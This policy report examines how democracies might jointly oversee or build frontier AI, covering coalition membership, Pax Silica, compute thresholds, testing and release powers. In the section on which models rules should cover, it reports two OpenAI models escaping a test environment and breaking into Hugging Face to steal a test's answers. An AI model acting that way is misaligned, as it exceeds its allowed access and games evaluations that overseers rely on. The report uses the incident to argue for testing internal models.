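# How democracies could jointly oversee and build highly capable AI, and how they could seek restraint from non-democratic states

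## What is being proposed, and what it would replace

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, nearly all in the United States and China, build these models, and any laws that govern them are national. Since 2023, researchers, company heads and some governments have proposed that democratic countries deal with the technology together. Some want shared rules, others want the countries to pool money, chips and scientists and build the models themselves, and a few want both. All of these proposals face the difficulty that China and other non-democratic states can keep developing AI regardless.

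The vocabulary is loose in this literature, "AGI" above all, so it helps to fix it at the start.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| AGI (artificial general intelligence) | AI able to do essentially all the economically useful work that people do |
| Superintelligence | AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks |
| Recursive self-improvement | AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems; writers call a very fast run of it an "intelligence explosion" |
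| Compute | The computing power that trains and runs AI; for training, the unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation |
| Compute threshold | An amount of training compute above which a rule applies |
| Model weights | The numbers that make up a trained model; whoever copies them has the model |
| Coalition of democracies | A group of democratic states that coordinate AI rules, supply chains and defence, whether or not they build AI together |
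| Joint project | An effort to develop frontier AI that several governments sponsor and oversee |
| Bridge powers | Mid-sized economies with substantial AI resources, other than the United States and China |
| State in good standing | A non-member that keeps a coalition's minimum rules and receives benefits in return |
| Pacing | Deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI capabilities advance, without necessarily stopping |
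| Verification | The means by which parties check that others keep an agreement |

### Who builds frontier AI

By December 2026 the leading AI models work as agents that plan, use software and often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have settled famous open problems in mathematics. They also write most of the code at the major AI companies, as Dario Amodei, who runs one of those companies, Anthropic, noted in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). He argues that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model proved such systems to be strategically important to nations because of what they can do in cyberattacks.

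Few organisations can afford to build at this level, mainly because of the compute required. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Oxford, puts the American share of the world's AI compute at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. The American and Chinese figures are rough. They match those in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), whose dataset covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance. An October 2026 estimate in *Geopolitics of AI*, a running data collection by the research group Epoch AI, has 72% of AI compute since 2022 ending up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The difference between 15% and 10% does not show a Chinese decline, because the methods differ and smuggling makes any Chinese figure uncertain.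 Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's compute through 2025.

Ownership is even more concentrated. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A developer in Nigeria or France can rent American computers through the cloud, but the computers' owners can change the terms, and so can the US government through its power over those owners.

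On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company shut both off for everybody, as Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. No other government had a vote on imposing the restrictions or on lifting them, which the department had done by 1 July. Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The German broadcaster DW noted that the department could bring the restrictions back.

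Abecassis and colleagues write that a country without its own frontier models must choose between dependency and weakness. If it adopts American or Chinese systems, the supplying state can withhold the best capabilities, take data or dictate the terms of trade, but if it holds back, it may fall behind in productivity, science and arms. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, regards the catastrophic risks of AI as global. His *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025) divides them into three kinds: destruction by weak actors who gain powerful tools, concentration of power among strong actors, and loss of control to the AI systems themselves.

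### Common rules, joint oversight, joint development

Words such as "coalition" and "international project" cover different undertakings, and the proposals mix them freely.

Under common rules, the lightest arrangement, each country passes compatible requirements, such as independent testing of a model before its release, and enforces them at home. Amodei's coalition is mainly of this kind, with every nation keeping full authority over its own affairs. Joint oversight goes further, with a body that answers to several governments examining models or deciding which training runs may go ahead. One example is the draft treaty in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a Forethought note by the philosopher William MacAskill. Members could train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP only with the approval of a new international organisation and under inspection to confirm that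 the model was not gaining any meaningful ability to automate AI research. Under joint development, the governments pay for the models, own them and decide on their release.

The difference matters because each approach leaves out something that another provides. Common rules would bind OpenAI and Google, but they alone would not give Canada a model to fall back on if Washington cut off access again. A European joint project could provide that fallback, but it would not inspect or slow anyone else. MacAskill's scheme combines all three approaches. Its members would build one system together, give up rival frontier training, and accept inspection of the large training runs that remain. It would therefore require far more of a government than Amodei's would.

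Governments have mostly discussed common rules. After a lunch of leaders and AI executives at the G7 summit in France on 17 June 2026, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, described a forum in which democratic countries would work on AI safety standards under American leadership. According to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026), Lehane also presented the standards as a way to secure continued access to frontier models. Because the lunch came five days after the Anthropic order, this sounded closer to a condition of access than a courtesy.

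### The four alternatives

Whether a democratic arrangement is worthwhile depends on the alternatives. MacAskill's Forethought note compares building AGI through a joint project of democracies, including the United States, with building it through regulated private companies, a project of the US government alone, or a global project under the United Nations. (He defines AGI as AI that does people's work more cheaply than they do at any level of expertise, a higher bar than many writers set.) The remaining alternative is an agreed halt. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose one in which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of training and restrict dangerous research, while today's safe applications stay in use.

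| Alternative | What it gains over a joint project of democracies | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated private companies | Less centralised, so less risk that someone abuses concentrated power; more innovation | No monopoly to end the race and leave time for managing risks; probably weaker security around model weights |
| US-only government project | Less bureaucracy, so less risk of falling behind or of incompetent handling; fewer parties who could leak secrets | Fewer constraints on one country's power, and so a higher risk of AI-enabled dictatorship; less legitimacy; less sharing of benefits; possibly a smaller lead |
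| UN-led project | More legitimacy; a better chance of including China, and so of avoiding a race or a conflict | Much less feasible; more concessions to authoritarian states; exposure to deadlock in the Security Council |
| Agreed halt | No race to superintelligence for as long as the halt lasts | Delay of whatever good more capable AI would do; dependence on verification between states that do not trust each other |

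MacAskill does not rate a halt. Of the options he does rate, he tentatively favours the joint project as the most desirable feasible one. The ratings are one philosopher's judgements, with no data behind them, and he published the note as work in progress on a line of research he did not plan to pursue. He doubts his own answer because the regime would be highly unusual, its decisions might be slow or bad, and it might concentrate more power than well-regulated private development would. The last concern seems the most serious, because the monopoly on AGI that would end the race would also give people a strong reason to try to seize control of the project.

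Of the alternatives, regulated private companies are the closest to the present situation, though there is little regulation today. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, neither of them meaningfully regulated. That is a little harsh, since California, New York and Illinois have passed transparency laws for frontier developers. But federal testing is voluntary. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers may offer a model to the US government for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners. Common rules are compatible with private development. Amodei wants private companies to go on building, governments to be able to block the release of a model that fails its tests, and the coalition to coordinate these rules across borders. MacAskill's comparison is about joint projects, so it cannot be used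 to judge such a coalition.

The case against leaving AGI to companies or to one government is stronger the faster one expects progress to be. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) starts from the possibility that an intelligence explosion turns the first AGI project into a de facto world government. Corporate boards have no experience governing political power, and a government that expected this outcome would probably take over the company anyway, in haste and without partners. A project under one government would leave the world exposed to that government's worst future leader. The note stresses that this argument is conditional on an intelligence explosion, so a reader who expects slower progress can give it less weight.

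The same note makes a strong argument against a UN-led project, which is that the United States would have to give up a great deal of power and will not do so. Its other argument is weaker. It relies on a survey in which 64% of people across 24 countries thought rule by a strong leader or the military was a good way of governing, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join an AGI project. But people's views on strong leaders at home are poor evidence of how their diplomats would vote on releasing a model. The UN's own process has reached the stage of a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva in July 2026, at a time of growing division between the US and China, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

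A halt has to bind the United States and China, the two countries furthest ahead. Even pacing, a milder proposal, lacks official backing. Before the US–China talks of September 2026, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, judged that key groups might not engage with pacing until one or both governments treated it as a priority, or at least a possibility.

### Why together, and what could go wrong

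One argument for democracies acting together is that they can check one another's power. *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023) warns that if a single country controls the most advanced AI and political upheaval then cripples its democracy, everyone is in danger. If several democracies have comparable systems, the others can counterbalance it. MacAskill adds that each member of a coalition will insist on checks because it fears being dominated by another, and that few democratic leaders want to be autocrats. Bengio's argument requires partners with comparable AI, which America's partners do not have, so a coalition formed today would need other checks, such as voting rules or shared physical control of data centres.

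The other argument is that countries that combine their resources may get further ahead of rivals than the United States would alone. A project with a comfortable lead can pause without falling behind when its systems are improving dangerously fast, and it has less reason to rush risky weapons into service. Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. The allies would add little compute to the American total, but they would contribute their role in the supply chain. MacAskill counts the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany as essential to that chain, and they could close it to a rival or, as he also points out, to the United States.

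The Chinese government cannot easily tell whether a democratic lead in AI is meant for caution or dominance. MacAskill concedes that a project without China could cause a race or a conflict. Bengio wanted his proposed laboratories barred from using AI for military or economic dominance, because such use would set off an arms race. The Decoder, a news site, called Amodei's plan "Cold War logic in AI clothing". Jordan Ryan argues in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026) that a closed bloc cannot see the risks that arise outside it, and that states excluded from writing the rules have little reason to follow them.

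Some of the division that critics fear already exists. Quartz (2026) reported that on the day of the G7 lunch, the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for a global AI cooperation organisation open to all countries. In August, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Pax Silica*, a draft US letter to 35 partner countries stated that they could not belong to both Pax Silica, a US-led supply-chain group, and China's rival framework. A coalition would therefore not start the race, but it could speed it up, especially if it cut off China's supply of chips and offered nothing in return. For that reason, the better proposals give as much attention to outsiders as to members.

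### The main proposals by date

- September 2023: Bengio proposes a network of independent non-profit laboratories, which democracies would fund, to develop defences against rogue AI.
- 2025: Washington launches Pax Silica, a non-binding group of what are now about two dozen countries, to secure supplies of AI models, chips and critical minerals.
- November 2025: Scher and colleagues publish their plan for a halt under US and Chinese leadership.
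- 24 November 2025: Abecassis and colleagues propose that bridge powers pool compute, talent and data to build frontier models of their own.
- 26 January 2026: MacAskill proposes "Intelsat for AGI", a US-led joint project modelled on the organisation that built the first global communications satellite network.
- 26 January 2026: a companion plan in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) has the United States pause frontier development for one month, once AI crosses set capability thresholds, and convene other nations to draft treaties.
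- June 2026: Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies with common rules, a shared chip supply and mutual defence.
- 13 June 2026: Ryan calls for a UN General Assembly process on verification, and for a body with authority to certify and restrict the most dangerous systems.
- 17 June 2026: at the G7, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind urge a US-led coalition and Sam Altman of OpenAI an international testing forum; Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, reports no binding commitments.
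- 17 June 2026: Wang Yi calls for a global organisation open to every country.
- September 2026: Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers, none of which can match the United States or China alone, can preserve some technological independence collectively.
- September 2026: 21 countries, the Netherlands among them, call for stronger international oversight of the most powerful AI, without the United States or China, as reported in The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026).
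- October 2026: Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urges Britain to help advance cooperation among middle powers.

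## Deciding which states belong

A government that wants to start one of these arrangements must decide early whom to invite, and the choice limits what it can do. A coalition cannot control the supply of the machines that print the most advanced chips without the Netherlands, and if China is not a member, the coalition's safety rules will not put inspectors in Chinese data centres. Some proposals select members by shared values, others by what a country can contribute or withhold. Under one plan, the smaller democracies would organise before approaching Washington. Critics of all closed groups would admit every state. Hardly anyone proposes simply testing whether a state is a democracy, and the one sizeable group that already exists does not apply that test.

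### Shared values

Amodei's coalition would start with democracies that already share an outlook, then admit countries he calls "less naturally aligned but prepared to meet the coalition's standards". He wants the benefits of joining and the disadvantages of staying outside to grow steadily, and he hopes the whole world will eventually join.

His design has six elements, most of which would benefit members. Members would trade chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny both to adversaries. They would use trade and regulatory policy to spread AI's economic benefits. For instance, if they harmonised their approval of medicines, drugs developed with AI's help could get through testing faster. Under mutual defence, they would protect one another against hostile AI, share intelligence, and make sure the group as a whole had enough cyberdefences, drones and classified compute.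 They would also coordinate economic support if AI put many people out of work, because an employment crisis in one country can spread to others.

The remaining two elements are closer to duties. Members would make their rules on biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks compatible, so that companies would not face a different test in every country. Their police and intelligence agencies would also work together against people who try to misuse AI. Finally, members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards similar to those Amodei proposes for the United States. He wants courts and legislatures to oversee autonomous weapons, and he wants a ban on using fully autonomous ones domestically. He would stop the government from buying personal data in bulk from private companies for surveillance. He would also give anyone facing adverse action by the state a right to AI at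 least as capable as the state's own.

The rule on repression is the real admission test, and it depends more on a state's conduct than on its constitution. A country with free elections could fail it, and the United States would fail it today because, as Amodei points out, American law still lets the government buy such data. Testing conduct addresses the danger directly and gives a monarchy or a one-party state something definite to do if it wants to join. But surveillance programmes are secret, and Amodei does not say who would examine them or who would rule on an application. Since members would keep their sovereignty, perhaps each would decide for itself whom to trust with chips. If so, an applicant with enough money or minerals would probably find a sponsor.

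### Leverage and trust

In his Forethought note, MacAskill chooses the founders based on what a joint project would need. He proposes the Five Eyes (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance, already have arrangements for sharing secrets, which matters because the project must protect its model weights from theft. The other four have hard power over AI through the chip supply chain. MacAskill admits that the list is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get meaningful international control over AGI, when the alternative is one nation making all the decisions.

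All nine founders are democracies, but later members need not be. Any government, or any company worth more than a trillion dollars, may join if it buys a share and accepts the rules, which include not training frontier models outside the project. MacAskill would encourage China to join, but he leaves it off the founding list because he presumes that the United States would refuse.

By the supply-chain criterion, Taiwan should come first because it is home to TSMC, but MacAskill leaves it out to raise the chance that China takes part. Taiwan could still apply as an ordinary member, and his draft treaty invites it under the name "Chinese Taipei", which it also uses at the Olympics.

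There are good objections to leaving Taiwan out of the founding group. MacAskill's case for the project includes persuading TSMC to expand and getting suppliers outside the project to refuse sales to countries that break its rules, so the plan relies on Taiwan's cooperation while denying it a founder's say. It also makes a concession to China before any bargaining. To join, China would have to give up independent frontier training and accept inspection, and it is hard to believe that Taiwan's absence from a list of founders would settle that decision. China could take the concession and stay out. It would be more cautious to leave Taiwan's status open until China had offered something in return.

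In MacAskill's favour, a founding seat for Taiwan in a treaty organisation might well rule out Chinese membership altogether, and ordinary membership still has some value. The United States has also included Taiwan in Pax Silica, its supply-chain group, without giving it a seat. Taiwan endorsed the group's principles through a separate joint statement and is not a formal signatory, according to Startmag's *All about Pax Silica, the American anti-China alliance for artificial intelligence*.

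### Allies first, Washington second

The order in which countries join affects what they can ask for. In MacAskill's sequence, a small group of other democracies forms a coalition before political pressure inside the United States leads it to open talks. The coalition negotiates as one, which gives its members more bargaining power and makes them a better check on American power once the project exists. He says it could threaten to withhold chips or lithography machines, close its markets to American AI, bar its citizens from working on American projects, or build its own "Airbus for AGI", named after the European aircraft maker.

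MacAskill concedes that many of these threats are far outside today's politics. He thinks they would become plausible if leaders believed that AGI was close, and that they might not need to be very credible, because the United States would keep control of most decisions. But if the allies' threats are weak, they will win only concessions that the United States doesn't much mind making.

The European Union has tried a mild version of this. Its governments approved joining Pax Silica in June 2026 only after American reassurances, and eastern members especially asked for guarantees on the flow of AI chips, according to Euractiv reporting cited by Startmag. Europe had leverage because the United States needs Dutch lithography machines and Nordic telecoms equipment as much as Europe needs Nvidia's chips. But the EU had less to withhold as a bloc because Sweden and Finland had signed on their own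 months before, and the Netherlands, Germany and Greece signed individually at the same summit.

Southeast Asian countries could try something similar. The Asia Society suggests that if more of them joined Pax Silica, they could negotiate together for investment in domestic mineral processing, for technology transfer, or for advance notice before the United States restricts their access to frontier models. Advance notice is a modest demand, but clearly a useful one after the Anthropic order of June 2026. It seems a more realistic first goal than a share in the control of AGI.

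This approach favors countries that have something to withhold and a reason to fear dependence. Democracy helps because the partners must trust one another, but the bargaining would work without it. The approach is weak because the United States can deal with the partners one at a time. Pax Silica already works that way. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* describes it as a hub-and-spoke model, with one common declaration and separate bilateral agreements through which the United States draws on each partner's strengths.

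### Open to every state

Ryan objects that a closed group cannot see risks outside it and lacks legitimacy with the states it excludes. He notes that developing countries appear once in Amodei's international plan, as recipients of benefits, although many are among the most exposed to biological and cyber attacks because they have little spare healthcare capacity and poorly defended infrastructure. He would give the most exposed states a central role in setting standards for testing and reporting. He also thinks exclusion is especially damaging to democracies, because their standing as rule-makers depends on letting others take part.

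Ryan uses nuclear oversight as his precedent. Governments designed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections for rivals as well as friends, and he wants AI institutions with similar reach in place before the danger arrives.

The usual reply is that a small group can agree quickly and widen later. MacAskill cites the satellite organisation Intelsat as an example. Durante, an academic at the National University of Singapore, similarly told Fortune (2025) that a small founding group would make early coordination on sensitive issues easier for Pax Silica, and that an "outer ring" of contributors such as the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) could come in later. Both countries have since joined Pax Silica.

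The history Ryan cites supports the opposing view. Negotiators spent a decade on a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty open to all states, and in 2001 the United States rejected the draft and left the negotiations. Ryan reasonably takes this as a reason to start early. But only about four years ago AI systems could barely write a line of code, so another decade-long negotiation would finish far too late.

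The objection about visibility is weaker than it appears, because inspectors need the host's consent to enter a data centre, and membership of a common organisation does not supply it. A closed coalition that negotiated an inspection agreement with Beijing would see much more in China than a universal body with no inspection rights. The complaint about legitimacy is harder to answer. Widening the coalition later usually means that latecomers accept rules others wrote, and a country with no say in those rules has less reason to refuse when someone wants to host a forbidden training run there or resell restricted chips. A coalition could meet part of this complaint by opening its work on testing standards to non-members while keeping chips and model weights inside. It could also work through the UN, whose forum on AI meets again in New York in May 2027, according to Brookings.

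### What exists: Pax Silica

Pax Silica is the nearest thing to a working coalition. Seven countries signed its declaration at the launch in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). In Fortune, Durante explains the founding list entirely in terms of usefulness. Japan and South Korea are central to advanced chip manufacturing, Australia has critical minerals, Britain contributes standards-setting and intelligence, and Israel brings high-end AI and defence technology.

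The *Pax Silica Declaration* commits its signatories to making supply chains more reliable, reducing "excessive dependencies", acting against dumping and overcapacity, and cooperating to protect sensitive technologies. They will also "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. The declaration contains no admission standard, voting rule, secretariat, or procedure for withdrawal or expulsion, and does not use the word "democracy".

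Some members are not democracies. Qatar and the UAE, the first to sign after the founders, are hereditary monarchies whose rulers voters cannot remove. Kazakhstan, which joined in June 2026, is an authoritarian presidential republic. Singapore holds elections, but one party has governed it since before independence. Canada, a democracy and one of the founders in MacAskill's proposal, is not a member. Bean reports that critics call the membership inconsistent because it leaves out Canada and Mexico, and call the initiative unfocused and centred on the United States. He still considers it the best available way to advance American technological leadership, though Amodei and MacAskill have other purposes in mind.

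Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who runs the initiative, is open about that purpose. In remarks at the Hudson Institute, he said America must win the AI race on innovation, supply chains and market share so that American-led systems become the global default. Countries qualify for the initiative by helping America achieve this goal.

In November 2026 a smaller group within Pax Silica signed the San Francisco Declaration, which is meant to combat the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology. The signatories were the seven founders, India and two Gulf monarchies, Qatar and the UAE (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). The declaration provides for five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).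 Neither the EU nor any of its members signed, although the Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes the most advanced lithography machines.

Pax Silica does not oversee AI models. Its declaration mentions frontier models only as one of many parts of the supply chain on which members might cooperate, and it sets no tests, compute threshold or inspections. If anything, the diplomacy around it favours lighter regulation. At the summit in June 2026, 35 countries signed a separate statement on "AI opportunity", committing to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Helberg said at the event that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

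Membership also doesn't protect a country's access to models. The American order against Anthropic that month made no exception for Britons, Japanese or anyone else whose government had signed the declaration. When The National asked about it, a State Department representative replied that American technological dominance and the protection of critical technologies are compatible, and that Pax Silica is "built exactly on that understanding". An ally could reasonably read this as a warning that the United States alone will decide who gets access.

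The initiative has also produced few tangible results so far, by Bean's count. They include a training scheme with Stanford University and a pilot to speed AI-related cargo through Panama. Pax Silica more than tripled its membership in eight months. This supports the argument that a small group can expand quickly, but only for groups that require very little of new members. No group has tried to expand this way with rules that would stop a member from training a model.

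### Being told to choose

The draft American letter of August 2026 would add a condition to Pax Silica membership by making partners choose between it and China's framework. Until then, a government could join to get chips and keep its other partnerships.

Kazakhstan is the test case for deciding which states belong, because it signed the American-led Pax Silica declaration in June and three weeks later became one of the 29 founders of China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. As of 22 October, no other Pax Silica signatory had joined the Chinese organization, according to Assel Bitabar's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* (RUSI, 2026). She explains that the country needs technology from both superpowers and wants a say in the rules. Both of its national supercomputers run on Nvidia chips, and the first came late because Kazakhstan had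 to wait for an American export licence. It also plans a $10 billion data-centre complex with 100,000 advanced processors.

Washington would therefore have considerable leverage if it forced Kazakhstan to choose, but there are reasons not to. Only one signatory had joined both groups by October, so there is little double membership to end, and the pressure would fall mostly on countries that have not committed to either side. Those countries would have to give up a voice in China's organisation for a group in which they have no vote. Amodei also wants to put countries outside his coalition at a disadvantage, but he offers them a standard they could meet. Demanding exclusivity would test only loyalty, and it would make it harder to bring China into a common arrangement later.

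### Hard cases

The table below applies the selective rules to three difficult applicants. Open membership would include all three, though Taiwan's status at the UN would remain a problem. The entries for the proposals are inferences from the rules, since Amodei discusses none of these applicants and MacAskill discusses only Taiwan.

| Applicant | Shared values | Leverage and trust | Allies first | Pax Silica so far |
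|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Qualifies | Not a founder; may apply later | Has the most to withhold, but relies on the United States for defence | Separate statement, no signature |
| India | Qualifies, if it will deny chips to adversaries | May buy in; no founder's role | Brings a huge market and many engineers | Signed both declarations |
| Qatar and the UAE | Only if they adopt the safeguards against repression | May buy in | Bring money and energy, but need American chips and protection | Signed both declarations |

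MacAskill's list gives India no founding role because India controls no essential step in chipmaking and is outside the Five Eyes. But India has nearly twice as many people as the nine founders together, so its exclusion would be hard to explain in a project presented as acting for democracies in general. Amodei's rule treats India better, but India would be asked to join an export blockade. It has long avoided formal alliances and might prefer to buy chips and stay uncommitted.

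Technical assurances from the Gulf states are no substitute for political ones, though a coalition may be tempted to treat them as such. The Abu Dhabi company G42 has proposed a system that would continuously show where its American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*. If it works, the system would largely address the fear that chips will leak to China. It would not by itself show whether the government uses those chips against its own population, which is the concern behind Amodei's standard. Applicants will offer to settle the easier of these two worries, so a coalition that wants Gulf money and electricity should decide in advance which it cares about.

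### Judging members, and expelling them

The most awkward case is a member that was a democracy when it joined but is ceasing to be one, and none of the designs handles it well. A member that began using AI for repression would violate Amodei's standards, but he doesn't specify who would judge the violation or what the penalty would be. MacAskill's draft treaty requires a two-thirds vote on several decisions, including whether to exclude a willing applicant, whether an outside state is in good standing, and how to enforce the organisation's agreements. It has no explicit clause for expelling a member. It also has no political test for members, so one could become a dictatorship without breaking the treaty as long as it respected the limits on training. The United States would hold a majority of the votes, so it could block any ruling against itself. In Pax Silica, the United States decides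 which states to invite and could presumably stop inviting a state that was ceasing to be a democracy.

Older organisations have also struggled to deal with members that abandon democracy. NATO's treaty has no expulsion clause. The EU can suspend a member's votes for a serious and persistent breach of its values, but only if all the other governments agree that the breach has occurred, so two offenders can protect each other. The Council of Europe can expel members, but it expelled Russia only in 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when Russia had long been an autocracy.

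A coalition on AI would have less time than any of them, and expulsion would recover only some of what a member had received. The group could cut off online access to a model within hours, as Anthropic did in June 2026, but chips it had already delivered would keep running, and nobody can take back a copy of model weights. These limits are a reason to give new or doubtful members revocable benefits first. They are also a reason to base suspension on conduct that outsiders can observe, such as refusing an inspection or deploying autonomous weapons against citizens, and to exclude the accused state from the vote.

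Even good rules of this kind would work only against smaller members. If the United States backslid, expelling it would do little good because it holds most of the world's AI compute. The other members could leave, but whether that was a serious threat would depend on what they had already built or kept under their own control.

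## Setting up common oversight of AI developers

Nearly all the developers that a coalition of democracies would want to supervise are American companies. A British or Japanese regulator can bar them from its market, but it cannot inspect a data centre in Texas, and a company may use a model internally before releasing it. Common oversight therefore has to give several governments a say over firms that only the US government can inspect or shut down.

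### Which models the rules cover

In his June essay, Amodei proposes covering every model above a compute threshold, but he gives no figure. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Laws in California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶, and MacAskill's draft treaty sets it at 10²⁷. Compute appeals to regulators because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas a model's abilities can be observed only once it exists.

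However, a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as algorithms improve. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Much of the progress that outsiders credited to bigger computers had come from better algorithms. If so, most of the year's new Claude models fall below the threshold in the Californian law that Anthropic supported, and they used less than a tenth of the compute needed to fall under MacAskill's treaty.

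The alternative is a capability threshold, which covers a model once it can do something specific, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. This targets the danger directly, but every candidate model has to be tested, and a developer that wants to avoid the rules has a reason to test carelessly. Covering companies rather than individual models would probably work better. Any developer above a certain size would register and open all its frontier work to inspection, and capability tests would then determine which of its models face stricter duties. California and New York partly follow this approach by placing heavier duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

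The rules also need to cover models that companies don't intend to release. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. OpenAI described one of them as an internal research prototype that it never meant to release (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A rule requiring testing before release would not have applied to that model. Companies should have to test a model before they first let it act on its own, even internally.

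### What to test for, and who does it

Amodei wants mandatory tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Automated research harms nobody directly, but it can make test results go out of date sooner. If a model can help build a much better successor within weeks, a regulator can learn little from last month's certificate about what the company is running now.

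His testers could be a government agency, like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for aircraft, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Private firms can probably hire scarce specialists faster than a ministry can. But if developers choose and pay their own testers, the testers will compete to please them, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. A regulator could remove most of that incentive by assigning the testers and setting their fees. For biological and cyber risks, government testers are hard to avoid because the best tests draw on classified knowledge. A coalition would have to decide which members may see it.

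According to Anthropic's *Policy* page, the company submits its systems to both the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute before deployment. The UK government therefore already examines an American company's models before release, but only because the company agrees to it.

### Who can stop a release

Under Amodei's plan, the government could block a model, or reverse its release, if an outside assessment showed unacceptable risk in one of the four areas. He wants safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

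The US government has already held up releases without any such safeguards. In June it cut off Anthropic's models. It also forced OpenAI to delay the full launch of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, after officials found capabilities like those that had prompted the earlier order. Nolan says these interventions came with few rules and little transparency. The government can evidently intervene when it wants to, but it has no published standard that a company could aim to meet or that an ally could hold it to.

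In a coalition, the power to stop a model would be uneven. The host government can prevent a company from training a model or using it at home, while the other members can only keep it off their own markets. Exclusion from the EU market would seriously threaten a company's revenue, but it would not stop a model that escapes from an American data centre or a criminal who uses one from somewhere else. The other members should therefore ask the host to accept a binding duty to act on their findings. For instance, if a member's institute showed that a model had crossed an agreed danger line, the host would have to suspend it for 30 days while a joint panel reviewed the evidence.

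Reversal is possible only while the model runs on computers the developer controls, so if the developer plans to publish the weights, the decision has to come before publication.

### How one country's finding binds another

The simplest arrangement is mutual recognition, in which each member accepts the others' test results. Companies like it because they take one test instead of one for each country. The risk is that every member comes to depend on the regulator in the developer's home country, which may be under pressure to favour its own industry. Aviation shows how this can go wrong. In March 2019, after a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed, China and the EU grounded the aircraft before the United States did. European regulators then carried out their own review and cleared it two months after the FAA did.

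Those events suggest an asymmetric rule for AI. A member's finding that a model is dangerous would take effect everywhere, at least provisionally, while other members would treat a finding that it is safe as strong evidence but could still reject it. The drawback is that any member could temporarily block an American product, and an ally with its own AI company might be tempted to do so. A time limit on suspensions and a requirement to show the test data would curb most of that abuse.

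*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposed an international organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions according to how well they enforce common standards, and leave individual companies to their national regulators. To put pressure on countries to comply, participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from an uncertified country, and could also refuse that country specialised chips. The proposal borrows from the international bodies that oversee civil aviation, shipping and controls on money laundering. The US Federal Aviation Administration already assesses other countries' aviation authorities in a similar way, and airlines from a country that fails cannot open new routes to the United States.

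Certification gives a country a reason to supervise its developers even if it doesn't care about the risk, and it can put pressure on states outside the coalition. It would work well against a small country that offered itself as a refuge for reckless developers. It is hard to imagine using it against the United States, because American companies use AI in almost everything they sell, and an import ban on that scale would hurt the countries imposing it at least as much as it hurt the United States.

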